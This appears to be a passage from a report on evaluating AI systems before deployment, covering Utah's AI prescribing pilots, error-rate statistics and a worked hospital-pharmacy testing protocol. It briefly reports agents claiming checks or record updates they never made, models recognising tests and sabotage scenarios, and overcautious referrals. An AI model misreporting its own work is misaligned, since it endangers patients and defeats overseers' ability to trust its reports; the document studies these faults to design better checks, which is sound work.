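Repeated use can still make secret test data less reliable. If a developer submits 20 equally good versions of a model to a test with a standard error of 4 points, and the errors are independent, the best score will be about 7 points too high on average, even though nobody has seen the test items. Limiting the number of submissions or replacing the data regularly would reduce this effect. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding faulty graders the way Zhu and colleagues did, so NIST has to check the graders itself or appoint someone to do it.

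For now, the program offers little help to someone choosing an agent. According to NIST's announcement, the program's first three tasks involve analyzing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety video. NIST warns that results on so few tasks don't predict performance in all real applications, and that publishing a score doesn't mean the government endorses the product.

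## Utah's staged approval of AI prescribing

Regulators can't judge from a benchmark score whether an AI system is ready to do part of a doctor's job. To find out, Utah is letting a few systems do such work under supervision, which it reduces as they build a track record. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its AI issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

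Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Utah relaxes certain professional rules for this one product for 12 months but explicitly doesn't endorse it. Nolla stays liable and can't use its terms of service to escape responsibility for physical harm.

### How the acne pilot works

KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes a process in which patients enter their medical and family history and upload photos of their face in different lighting. The AI analyzes the photos and recommends a treatment, and the prescription can go straight to a pharmacy. Patients then check in weekly, and those who aren't improving move to a human clinician.

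The AI can prescribe only low-risk creams and gels, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* rules out all oral drugs, including isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects. The software must also block or refer anyone under 18, anyone pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne or organ impairment. The state calls these rules hard stops. They probably protect patients more than any test score could, because a poor choice among mild creams seldom does lasting harm. The larger danger is treating someone who shouldn't be in the pilot, such as a pregnant patient.

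Supervision loosens in three stages. The middle column below is based on Bruce and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), and the last column is based on the state's FAQ.

| Stage | Press accounts | State's FAQ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve every prescription |
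| 2 | The AI issues prescriptions up to the 500th patient, and a physician reviews them daily | Physicians review prescriptions weekly |
| 3 | A physician checks a weekly sample | Physicians check at least 10% each month, plus every reported adverse event or disagreement |

The accounts also differ on when the second stage ends. Nolla's chief medical advisor, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that it covers about 500 further patients, so it would end near the 600th patient. The safety protocol attached to the agreement is the binding version.

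To leave the first stage, the AI must match physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time and miss no hard stops. Over 100 cases, the agreement rule is a weak test because a system with a true agreement rate of 92% would pass about 18% of the time. The "hundreds of cases" requested in the FAQ would make the test stricter, but 100 patients can supply that many only if each needs several decisions. The rule on hard stops is more useful because it targets the dangerous errors.

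Nolla must report any severe adverse event or critical system failure within 24 hours. Autonomous prescribing then pauses automatically, and physicians go back to approving every prescription. The state can also end the pilot at any time. The automatic pause depends on Nolla learning of the harm, and a patient who reacts badly to a cream may see another doctor without telling Nolla.

Fadul says the company tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. If both figures describe the same cases, clinicians may have disagreed with as many as 400 recommendations. Those disagreements would matter much more if the clinicians thought the patient needed a doctor than if they preferred a different cream.

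### The earlier renewal pilot

Utah announced its first AI prescribing pilot in January 2026. In the pilot, Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that 191 drugs are eligible, including psychiatric medications and birth control.

Deseret News (2026) reports that before the program started, Doctronic gave regulators a comparison of its AI with clinicians on 500 urgent-care cases. The AI reached the same diagnosis as the clinician in four out of five cases and chose a compatible treatment in 99%, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). These results are weak evidence of how well the AI handles renewals, because urgent care mostly involves new complaints, whereas renewing a blood-pressure drug means deciding whether it still works and whether the patient is overdue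 for a blood test.

In the first five months of the pilot, a physician still reviewed every case. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of these cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as lab results, for the remaining 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

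A second physician then reviewed the disputed renewals. At least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the renewals the AI recommended, so the second must have approved about two-thirds of the disputed ones. This procedure can only raise the AI's score, because the second physician didn't review the renewals that the first had approved. If both physicians had to approve, the figure would be at most 91%.

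The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, offers a better comparison, showing that the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Most disagreements carried mild risk. These results are encouraging, but Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

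The state also tightened the pilot's rules. Doctronic could originally apply to move to the second phase after 250 prescriptions in total, little more than one for each of the 191 drugs. Now each group of medications needs 250 of its own. The state also removed from the list the barbiturate butalbital and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide, which can itself cause dangerous rhythms. Expert reviewers had vetted the pilot before it began but evidently hadn't settled which drugs belonged in it.

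### What a clean record proves

Agreement rates include many harmless differences of opinion, so a regulator will care more about serious errors. Suppose that an AI makes a serious error in a share p of cases and that the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no serious errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a record this clean would turn up only 5% of the time:

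$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The table's last column gives the chance that a system with one serious error per 1,000 cases would make no serious errors over a run of that length.

| Cases without a serious error | Upper bound on the error rate | Chance of a clean record at 1 error per 1,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
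| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | Practically zero |

The 3% figure is an upper bound on the rate of serious errors. The true rate may be far lower, but 100 clean cases are too few to show that. Nolla's AI could therefore start issuing prescriptions by itself with a record that is still compatible with a serious error in one patient out of 33. One serious error among 500 patients would raise the bound from 0.6% to about 0.95%.

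Showing that serious errors occur in fewer than one case in 100,000 takes about 300,000 reviewed cases without a serious error. If physicians review only a tenth of the prescriptions, as the third stage allows, that would take three million prescriptions. Verifying aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take three billion hours without such a failure, so a track record alone can't establish safety at that level.

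Earlier tests can help. If Nolla's 10,000 cases contained no serious errors, the upper bound on the serious error rate would be 0.03%, much lower than the first 500 patients can establish. That bound would hold for Utah only if the cases resembled its patients and someone had checked them for serious errors as well as for agreement.

### Why the true error rate could be higher

The calculation assumes that cases are independent, but they often aren't. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people return right away to renew a second or third drug. If the AI has misunderstood a patient's kidney disease, it may get all three renewals wrong. In the extreme case, if each patient had five prescriptions that always succeeded or failed together, 500 error-free prescriptions would count as only 100 cases, and the bound would rise back to 3%.

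Reviewers also miss some serious errors. If they catch only a share s of them, the bound becomes 3/(sn). With one reviewer who catches half, the bound is 6% after 100 patients. A second reviewer who independently catches half would lower it to 4%, which is a good argument for the two physicians in Nolla's first stage. Their independence is doubtful, however, if both see the AI's recommendation before forming an opinion. The state could measure s directly by adding cases with known errors to the queue, as careful benchmark builders test a grader with bad submissions. Reviewers also can't see some harms at the time of review, because a prescription that looks sensible can cause a reaction a week later.

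A clean record also applies only to the version of the software that produced it. Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians found many referrals overcautious. That may well help patients, but the tuned system would approve borderline cases that the old one referred to a doctor, and the old record contains no AI approvals of that kind. Strictly, the count should restart at zero after such a change, but restarting it after every small fix would make improvement very slow. Regulators therefore need a way to judge which changes are large enough to require a new count.

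A change in Nolla's mix of patients could raise its error rate without any change to the AI. Suppose that five of its first 100 patients have rosacea, which can look like acne in a photograph. Even if the AI handles all five correctly, the exact upper bound on its error rate for such patients is 45%, so advertising that attracts more of them could raise the overall error rate. Fadul would eventually like to treat patients from age 13, and the company is considering prescribing birth control. The acne record would provide little support for either. Utah's new rule of 250 prescriptions per medication group partly addresses this, but 250 prescriptions without an error would still leave an upper bound of 1.2% for the group, and a group can contain both safer and riskier drugs.

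### Simulated patients, real office work and a randomized trial

Simulated cases avoid some of these difficulties. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study in which an AI system and generalist physicians worked through cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

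Here both sides faced the same cases and the correct answers were known, which Utah's reviewers can't count on. Researchers can also include many rare diseases without endangering anyone. But the AI's lead shrank from 47 points to 33 when the cases became more ordinary, so the result depends heavily on which cases are chosen. Simulated patients also don't take blurry photos or forget to mention a pregnancy. Results like these justify trying a system on real patients with a doctor checking its work, but not removing the doctor, particularly as the AI was still wrong on a fifth of the typical cases.

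Epoch AI instead tested six models on its own staff's work, as described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). People graded the results against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and no model met it on any task. Two of Anthropic's Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

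This evidence is unusually direct for an employer because it comes from the employer's own tasks and standard. It justifies Epoch's decisions to keep people responsible for this work and to choose Fable 5.2 over GPT-6.2 Astra to assist them. Other organizations can copy the method, but they can't assume the same result for their own tasks. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason for concern about replacing the reviewing physicians with another AI.

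None of this evidence shows whether patients end up better off, because that requires a comparison group. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, without raising more false alarms. Because the women were assigned at random, the AI probably caused the difference. The trial justifies using this kind of AI to support radiologists in similar screening programs, but it didn't test the AI without a radiologist.

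Even a trial this large couldn't establish whether AI reduces the number of cancers found between screenings. They were 12% less common with AI, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Rare harms are even harder to detect. A trial needs about 23,500 patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an increase in serious harm from one patient in 1,000 to two in 1,000. Utah's pilot has no comparison group, so if Nolla's patients improve, the pilot won't show whether they would have done as well with a dermatologist or an over-the-counter cream.

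### Whether to learn from use or wait for more evidence

Utah's case for starting now is partly that residents already have trouble getting care. Zach Boyd, who directs the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, points to long waits, high prices and a shortage of health workers. His office estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care. Pavelle, whose company sells renewals and so has an interest in the number, attributes about 30% of missed medication to the trouble of getting a prescription. The state also wants data from real use before it changes the law permanently. Some of what it needs to know, such as how patients answer the AI's questions, is hard to learn any other way. Even OpenAI had to check its forecasts from replayed conversations against what happened after release.

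Doctors' groups object mainly to the later stages. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the renewal agreement only after it was made, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. State officials declined because a physician was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That was a good reason to continue the first phase, but it doesn't show that 250 reviewed prescriptions are enough to begin the second. The office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

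The American College of Physicians opposes renewals without a physician's review at the time, arguing that a renewal request can be the moment when a doctor notices a worsening condition. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, also rejects the idea that renewals are low-risk paperwork. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* describes a more selective view, in which renewals might help people keep taking their medication but are riskier for drugs whose doses change often and for patients whose health can change quickly.

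That distinction seems right, and it follows from the state's principle that harmful and irreversible errors require more evidence. A 3% bound may be acceptable for acne creams, given the exclusions and 24-hour access to a clinician. For a drug like flecainide, even 0.6% would be much too high, and no realistic pilot could lower the bound enough. Such drugs should stay with physicians unless stronger evidence comes from elsewhere.

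Federal regulators could demand that evidence. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Utah says its pilots don't interfere with the FDA's authority. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene in the renewal program, which leaves most of the checking to Utah.

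Utah could run a randomized trial within the pilot. While physicians still approve every prescription, the state could randomly assign some willing patients to ordinary care and compare their outcomes with those of patients who use the AI, at little extra risk. A trial of a few hundred patients would be too small to reveal rare harms, but it could show whether people get treated sooner and whether their skin improves. Utah's slides for the licensing board list clinical trials as one of four possible long-term models for regulating medical AI. Another is a "digital residency", in which an AI would train under state supervision before it could practice.

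## A protocol for deciding whether to deploy an agent

Utah sets its conditions one product at a time. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) proposes a general procedure: use methods from psychology to build a profile of an agent's dispositions, then use the profile to decide where the agent may work and how closely people should supervise it. This is the fullest published attempt to connect psychological measurement to deployment decisions. The procedure is untested, and the paper gives no item bank, reliability figures or pass marks.

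### The eight dimensions

They call the profile a Machine Mindprint. Using it doesn't require settling whether agents have minds, because a tester can count how often an agent gives in to pressure either way.

| Dimension | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches how often the agent is right |
| Source integrity | Whether it separates what it received, looked up, inferred and made up |
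| Suggestibility resistance | Whether it keeps a correct answer under pressure or new wording |
| Context stability | Whether it keeps its commitments and describes its abilities consistently |
| Expressive alignment | Whether its tone suits the situation without false intimacy |
| Tool integrity | Whether it picks the right tool and reports what the tool returned |
| Drift monitoring | How far the other scores have moved since the last version |
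| Distributional grounding | Whether the word frequencies in its output look like those of well-founded text |

The most useful idea behind the list comes from signal detection theory, which separates two causes of a wrong assertion. An agent may lack the sensitivity to tell an outdated lab result from a current one, or it may detect the difference but answer anyway because its threshold for answering is too low. Raising the threshold fixes the second problem but leads to more refusals, and it does little to fix the first.

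Only distributional grounding comes with original data. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) reports that word frequencies in the output of six models follow nearly the same curve, and it treats departures from that curve as a sign that the model is making things up. In a pilot on news summaries, a score based on this idea separated errors from correct text with an AUC of 0.585, little better than guessing. The score can't detect reasoning errors in ordinary vocabulary, and the paper recommends it only as a first filter that takes little compute. It would be of little use in a pharmacy, because "kidney function is normal" is an ordinary phrase whether or not it is true.

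### From profile to decision

The Trust Protocol is the procedure for using the profile. A tester defines each dimension as observable behavior and writes probes, tasks or conversations designed to bring that behavior out. The tester then varies and repeats the probes, checks that the scores are reliable and valid, and interprets the profile for one field of work. The result is a decision to approve, supervise, restrict or decline the agent. After deployment, the tester repeats the probes on a schedule, and separate software checks each output before it can trigger an action.

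Self-reports have predicted behavior poorly, which strongly supports the preference for testing behavior over relying on self-description. But Kocielnik and colleagues also found that a questionnaire can change later behavior in the same conversation. Probes that share a conversation could distort each other in the same way, so each needs a new conversation unless the tester is studying long ones. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin list six families of probes as a minimum, but none is devoted to tool integrity, which they consider the dimension closest to practical consequences.

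Varying the wording, the order of the evidence or the user's apparent authority shows whether an agent's decision depends on things that shouldn't matter. It also makes answers harder to memorize. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin expect this variety to keep models from adapting to tests they recognize, but new wording doesn't help when the task itself reveals the test, as it did in Souly and colleagues' sabotage scenarios.

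The proposal is most likely to have trouble with the reliability and validity checks, since nobody has shown that the eight dimensions are stable or distinct. Questionnaires have done badly on both counts, as the results of Hung and of Plisiecki and colleagues showed. Behavioral probes may do better, but testing this would require giving the whole battery to many agents.

Repeated testing after release is easier to defend because a product can change under the same name, as GPT-3.5 did in Truong and colleagues' safety estimates.

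The weakest step is the decision. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin give each dimension a different weight in medicine, law or finance, but they don't explain how much a good score on one should offset a bad score on another. Two hospitals could therefore follow the protocol, measure the same profile and reach opposite decisions.

### A rule for the decision

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, supply such a rule. Their method, developed at the data company Scale AI, evaluates the agent together with the people who check its work. Suppose the agent's answer goes through without review in a share c of cases and is right in a share a of those. Reviewers handle the rest and get a share a_h of them right. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

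$$R=c\,a+(1-c)\,a_h$$

Two agents with the same accuracy can need very different amounts of supervision, depending on how well their confidence predicts whether they are right. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time, its reviewers are right 95% of the time, and the target for overall accuracy is 90%. If the agent's confidence doesn't predict which answers are right, people have to review two-thirds of the cases. If its most confident 62.5% of answers are right 87% of the time, people only have to review the other 37.5%.

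Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agents on questions about patient records in 750 cases and found that agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%, but to qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 29.6%. The exact review percentages depend on the success rate the analysis assumes for reviewers. A target of 76% is also far too low for work where nothing else would catch errors.

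The statistical procedure is more useful than these particular results. The tester chooses the review rule using one set of cases, then tests it unchanged on another. The arrangement qualifies only if the lower confidence bound on its reliability reaches the target. If it fails, the tester can't adjust the rule and retest it on the same cases.

### An illustration: renewals in a hospital pharmacy

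The example below uses an invented hospital, agent and test results to show how these parts could fit together. The hospital's pharmacy receives 200 requests a day to renew prescriptions. The agent reads the request and the patient's record, then approves a 90-day renewal or refers the request to a pharmacist. It can't start a drug or change a dose.

The hospital has to decide whether the agent may approve renewals of 40 low-risk drugs on its own. This requires a falsifiable claim, which here is that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the renewals the agent approves are harmful. The rate has to be a share of approvals, not of requests, because otherwise the agent could improve it by referring nearly everyone. The hospital also requires the agent to approve at least half of the requests, since a lower share wouldn't save enough work.

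The agent approves 60% of requests, or 120 a day. If exactly 1 in 1,000 of those approvals were harmful, there would be about 44 harmful approvals a year. That might be tolerable if most of the harm is mild and reversible and the pharmacists' own rate, which the hospital should measure, is no lower. It wouldn't be tolerable for blood thinners or opioids, so the pharmacy's software blocks the agent from approving them. Testing can't replace that block. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial safety standard that requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. Supporting such a claim would take 300,000 approvals with no harmful ones, or almost seven years at this pharmacy.

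The hospital tests one model version with one scaffold, including its instructions, tools, retry rules and settings. For a buyer of a complete system, Hardy and colleagues treat how well the model and scaffold work together as part of what the test measures, so the hospital can't substitute a score from another scaffold. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku 4.5 under one scaffold, tied with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 under another, and came last under a third. The hospital records the configuration, the test date, the known limits of the results and an expiry date in what Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin call a Validity Passport.

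A harmful approval is a renewal that a pharmacist with the full record should have stopped because it could injure the patient. Two pharmacists judge each approval independently, and a third settles disagreements. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) proposes that judges whose scores decide a deployment should reach an agreement of at least 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The cutoff is a convention, but the reasoning behind it is sound. Caban cites a study in which three psychiatrists rated chatbots' answers about mental health and agreed less than chance would predict. When judges disagree this much, evaluators should define what they are judging more precisely and keep the cutoff.

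The hospital should measure agreement on a set of 200 approvals chosen so that half are harmful. An ordinary sample of 200 would probably contain no harmful approvals to disagree about.

Pharmacists write 300 test cases, many with a trap, such as a kidney result that worsened after the last renewal. Before testing the agent, the hospital runs programs that approve everything, refer everything or do nothing, to check that the grader fails them where it should.

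The hospital also needs to check its simulated patients. Caban cites tests on τ-bench in which agents' success varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations were less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. Caban suggests running at least 50 tasks with both simulated and real users and comparing the results for each group. The hospital can avoid part of the problem by using the wording of real messages.

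The agent attempts each case five times unchanged and three times with a rewording, a missing lab result or a failed lookup. That makes 2,400 rollouts, but they cover only 300 cases. For this reason, Chatrath and colleagues keep repeated runs of the same case together, and do the same for several cases from one patient. The repetitions show whether the agent is consistent, but they don't count toward the thousands of cases required for the main claim.

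**Behavioral probes.** The hospital tests what the agent does instead of asking it how careful it is. In one probe, a patient falsely writes that a doctor has already agreed to the renewal, and the hospital compares the agent's decision with its decision on the same case without that sentence. Another probe compares the checks the agent says it made with the log of its tool calls. Bousetouane (2026) found in *Human-on-the-Bridge* that agents built on leading models sometimes claimed to have updated a record without calling the tool, or skipped a mandatory compliance check. Bousetouane's company makes software for this kind of testing, but a program can verify these faults without anyone's judgment.

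**Replaying past requests.** The 300 written cases contain too many traps to show how often the agent would do harm in ordinary work. To estimate that rate, the hospital replays real requests from the past year, one per patient. It restores each patient's record to its state on the day of the request and removes the pharmacist's decision. The agent works on a read-only copy, and its instructions don't mention a test. If it asks a question that the old messages don't answer, the request counts as a referral. Bousetouane points out that replay may miss rare or new dangers, so the hospital still needs the written cases.

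### Setting the error limits

By the calculation used for Utah's pilot, 3,000 approvals with no harmful ones would support the claim with 95% confidence. But a good agent can fail this test by chance, and the hospital can allow for this by reviewing more approvals. The last column shows how often an agent with a true rate of 1 harmful approval in 10,000 would pass.

| Harmful approvals allowed | Approvals to review | Chance that the good agent passes |
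|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 3,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 97% |

The hospital has to choose a row before it sees any results. If it planned on 3,000 but could extend the review to 4,750 after finding one harmful approval, an agent with a true rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

It chooses 4,750 approvals, which takes about 7,900 requests because the agent refers 40% of them. If planted errors show that the reviewing pharmacists catch only 90% of harmful approvals, the number rises to about 5,300. Pan and colleagues warn that deployment decisions can change depending on who judges and which requests are in the sample, so a second pair of pharmacists should recheck part of it.

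Suppose the agent passes, with one harmful approval in 4,750. The hospital also has the agent's results on 300 written cases and 300 probes.

| What the tests check | Required | Result |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refers patients whom the rules exclude | 100% | 100% |
| Keeps its decision under pressure from the patient | 97% | 99% |
| Makes the same decision in all five runs | 95% | 97% |
| Refers the request when a lookup fails | 98% | 99% |
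| Claims only checks that it made | 99% | 90% |

The agent's overall pass rate is 97%. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a gate that approves an agent if it passes at least 95% of simulated tests and requires a person's approval if it passes between 80% and 95%. That gate would approve this agent, but the hospital's rule would not, because each row has its own limit and the agent fails the last one. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) likewise proposes limiting how far strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, and blocking release when a mandatory control fails.

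Blocking this agent is justified even though its rate of harm in the replay was low, because in 10% of the probe's tests it claimed a check it hadn't made. Suppose it skips the kidney check equally often in real work and approves the renewal each time. If kidney function has worsened in 1 in 2,000 of the pharmacy's patients, the skipped checks cause one harmful approval in 20,000, too few to show up in the replay of last year's patients. If a new clinic sends patients among whom 1 in 20 have worsened kidney function, the rate among them is 1 in 200.

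The hospital could program the pharmacy's software to reject any approval without a logged kidney check. That would probably solve the problem, but it changes the scaffold, so the hospital has to test the new combination.

### Deploying in stages

If the repaired agent passes, it spends the first four weeks deciding every request in parallel with the pharmacists, and only their decisions count. This produces about 3,400 would-be approvals on current requests and shows whether the live record system behaves like the copy. The agent then approves renewals by itself for the ten safest drugs, while pharmacists check every approval before the medicine leaves the building. Later it handles all 40 drugs, and pharmacists check a random 10% of approvals.

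The hospital also needs a rule for responding to errors. Even an agent with a true rate of 1 harmful approval in 5,000 has a 45% chance of making at least one over 3,000 approvals. Withdrawing the agent after a single error would therefore remove many agents that meet the standard. A better rule is to pause approvals for the drug involved, investigate, and return to full checking if a second error follows or the first one is severe.

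The 10% sample is slow to reveal an increase in harmful approvals. If the rate rises to 5 in 1,000, pharmacists who check 12 approvals a day will take 17 days on average to find the first harmful one, and by then the agent will have made about ten. Checking every approval would have a 95% chance of finding at least one within five days. The hospital should therefore return to full checking for at least five days after each update.

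### Retesting after updates

Changing an agent's model, instructions, tools or retry rules makes it a different agent, and the old evidence applies to it only in part. The hospital can match the retest to the change. It reruns the 300 written cases after correcting the wording of patient messages, but a change of model requires both rerunning those cases and repeating the replay.

The hospital guards against unannounced changes by asking for a fixed version in its contract and rerunning 60 of the written cases every week. If a change makes the agent fail 5% of cases like these, the weekly run has a 95% chance of catching it. The weekly run has almost no chance of detecting a rise in harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, so it doesn't replace the replay.

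### Where the requirements conflict

Fresh test cases protect against memorization, but scores on different cases aren't directly comparable. The hospital keeps the 60 weekly cases in every version of the test as anchors, except any that seem to have leaked, and replaces the other 240 each year.

Realism conflicts with safety because the most realistic test gives the agent the live system, where a mistake could reach a patient. A copy prevents that but may contain signs that it is a copy, and Anthropic's incidents showed that a model can also mistake a real system for a simulated one. The hospital makes the copy as faithful as it can, blocks its connection to the dispensing system, and has someone verify the block from outside. It accepts that some uncertainty about how the agent will behave on the live system will remain until the first stage of deployment.

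Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin ask for rotating probes that models can't learn, and for open protocols and shared data that others can replicate. A test can meet both demands only if some parts are more open than others. The hospital can publish its definitions, grading rules, sample sizes and retired cases, and keep the current cases secret. Patient records can't leave the hospital, so an outside auditor has to inspect the replay on site. Other researchers can then repeat the method, though they can't reproduce the exact result.

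The hardest conflict is between the time retesting takes and the pace of updates. If pharmacists judge each of 4,750 approvals twice, at three minutes per judgment, the review takes 475 hours. A hospital can't do that every month. It can avoid most of the work by replaying the same requests through the new version and reviewing only the approvals that the old version had referred. If there are 150 of these, the review takes 15 hours.

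This shortcut is sound only while the cases stay independent of the agent's development. If the vendor learns which request led to the harmful approval and fixes it, the new version will pass that request even if it hasn't improved on similar ones. Chatrath and colleagues require new cases whenever someone changes the arrangement after seeing the results, which here would take another 475 hours. The hospital could show the vendor failures only from a separate practice set, not from the replay. It could also accept fewer updates. Two a year with full retests would take 950 hours, and between updates the pharmacy would run an older model with a known error rate.
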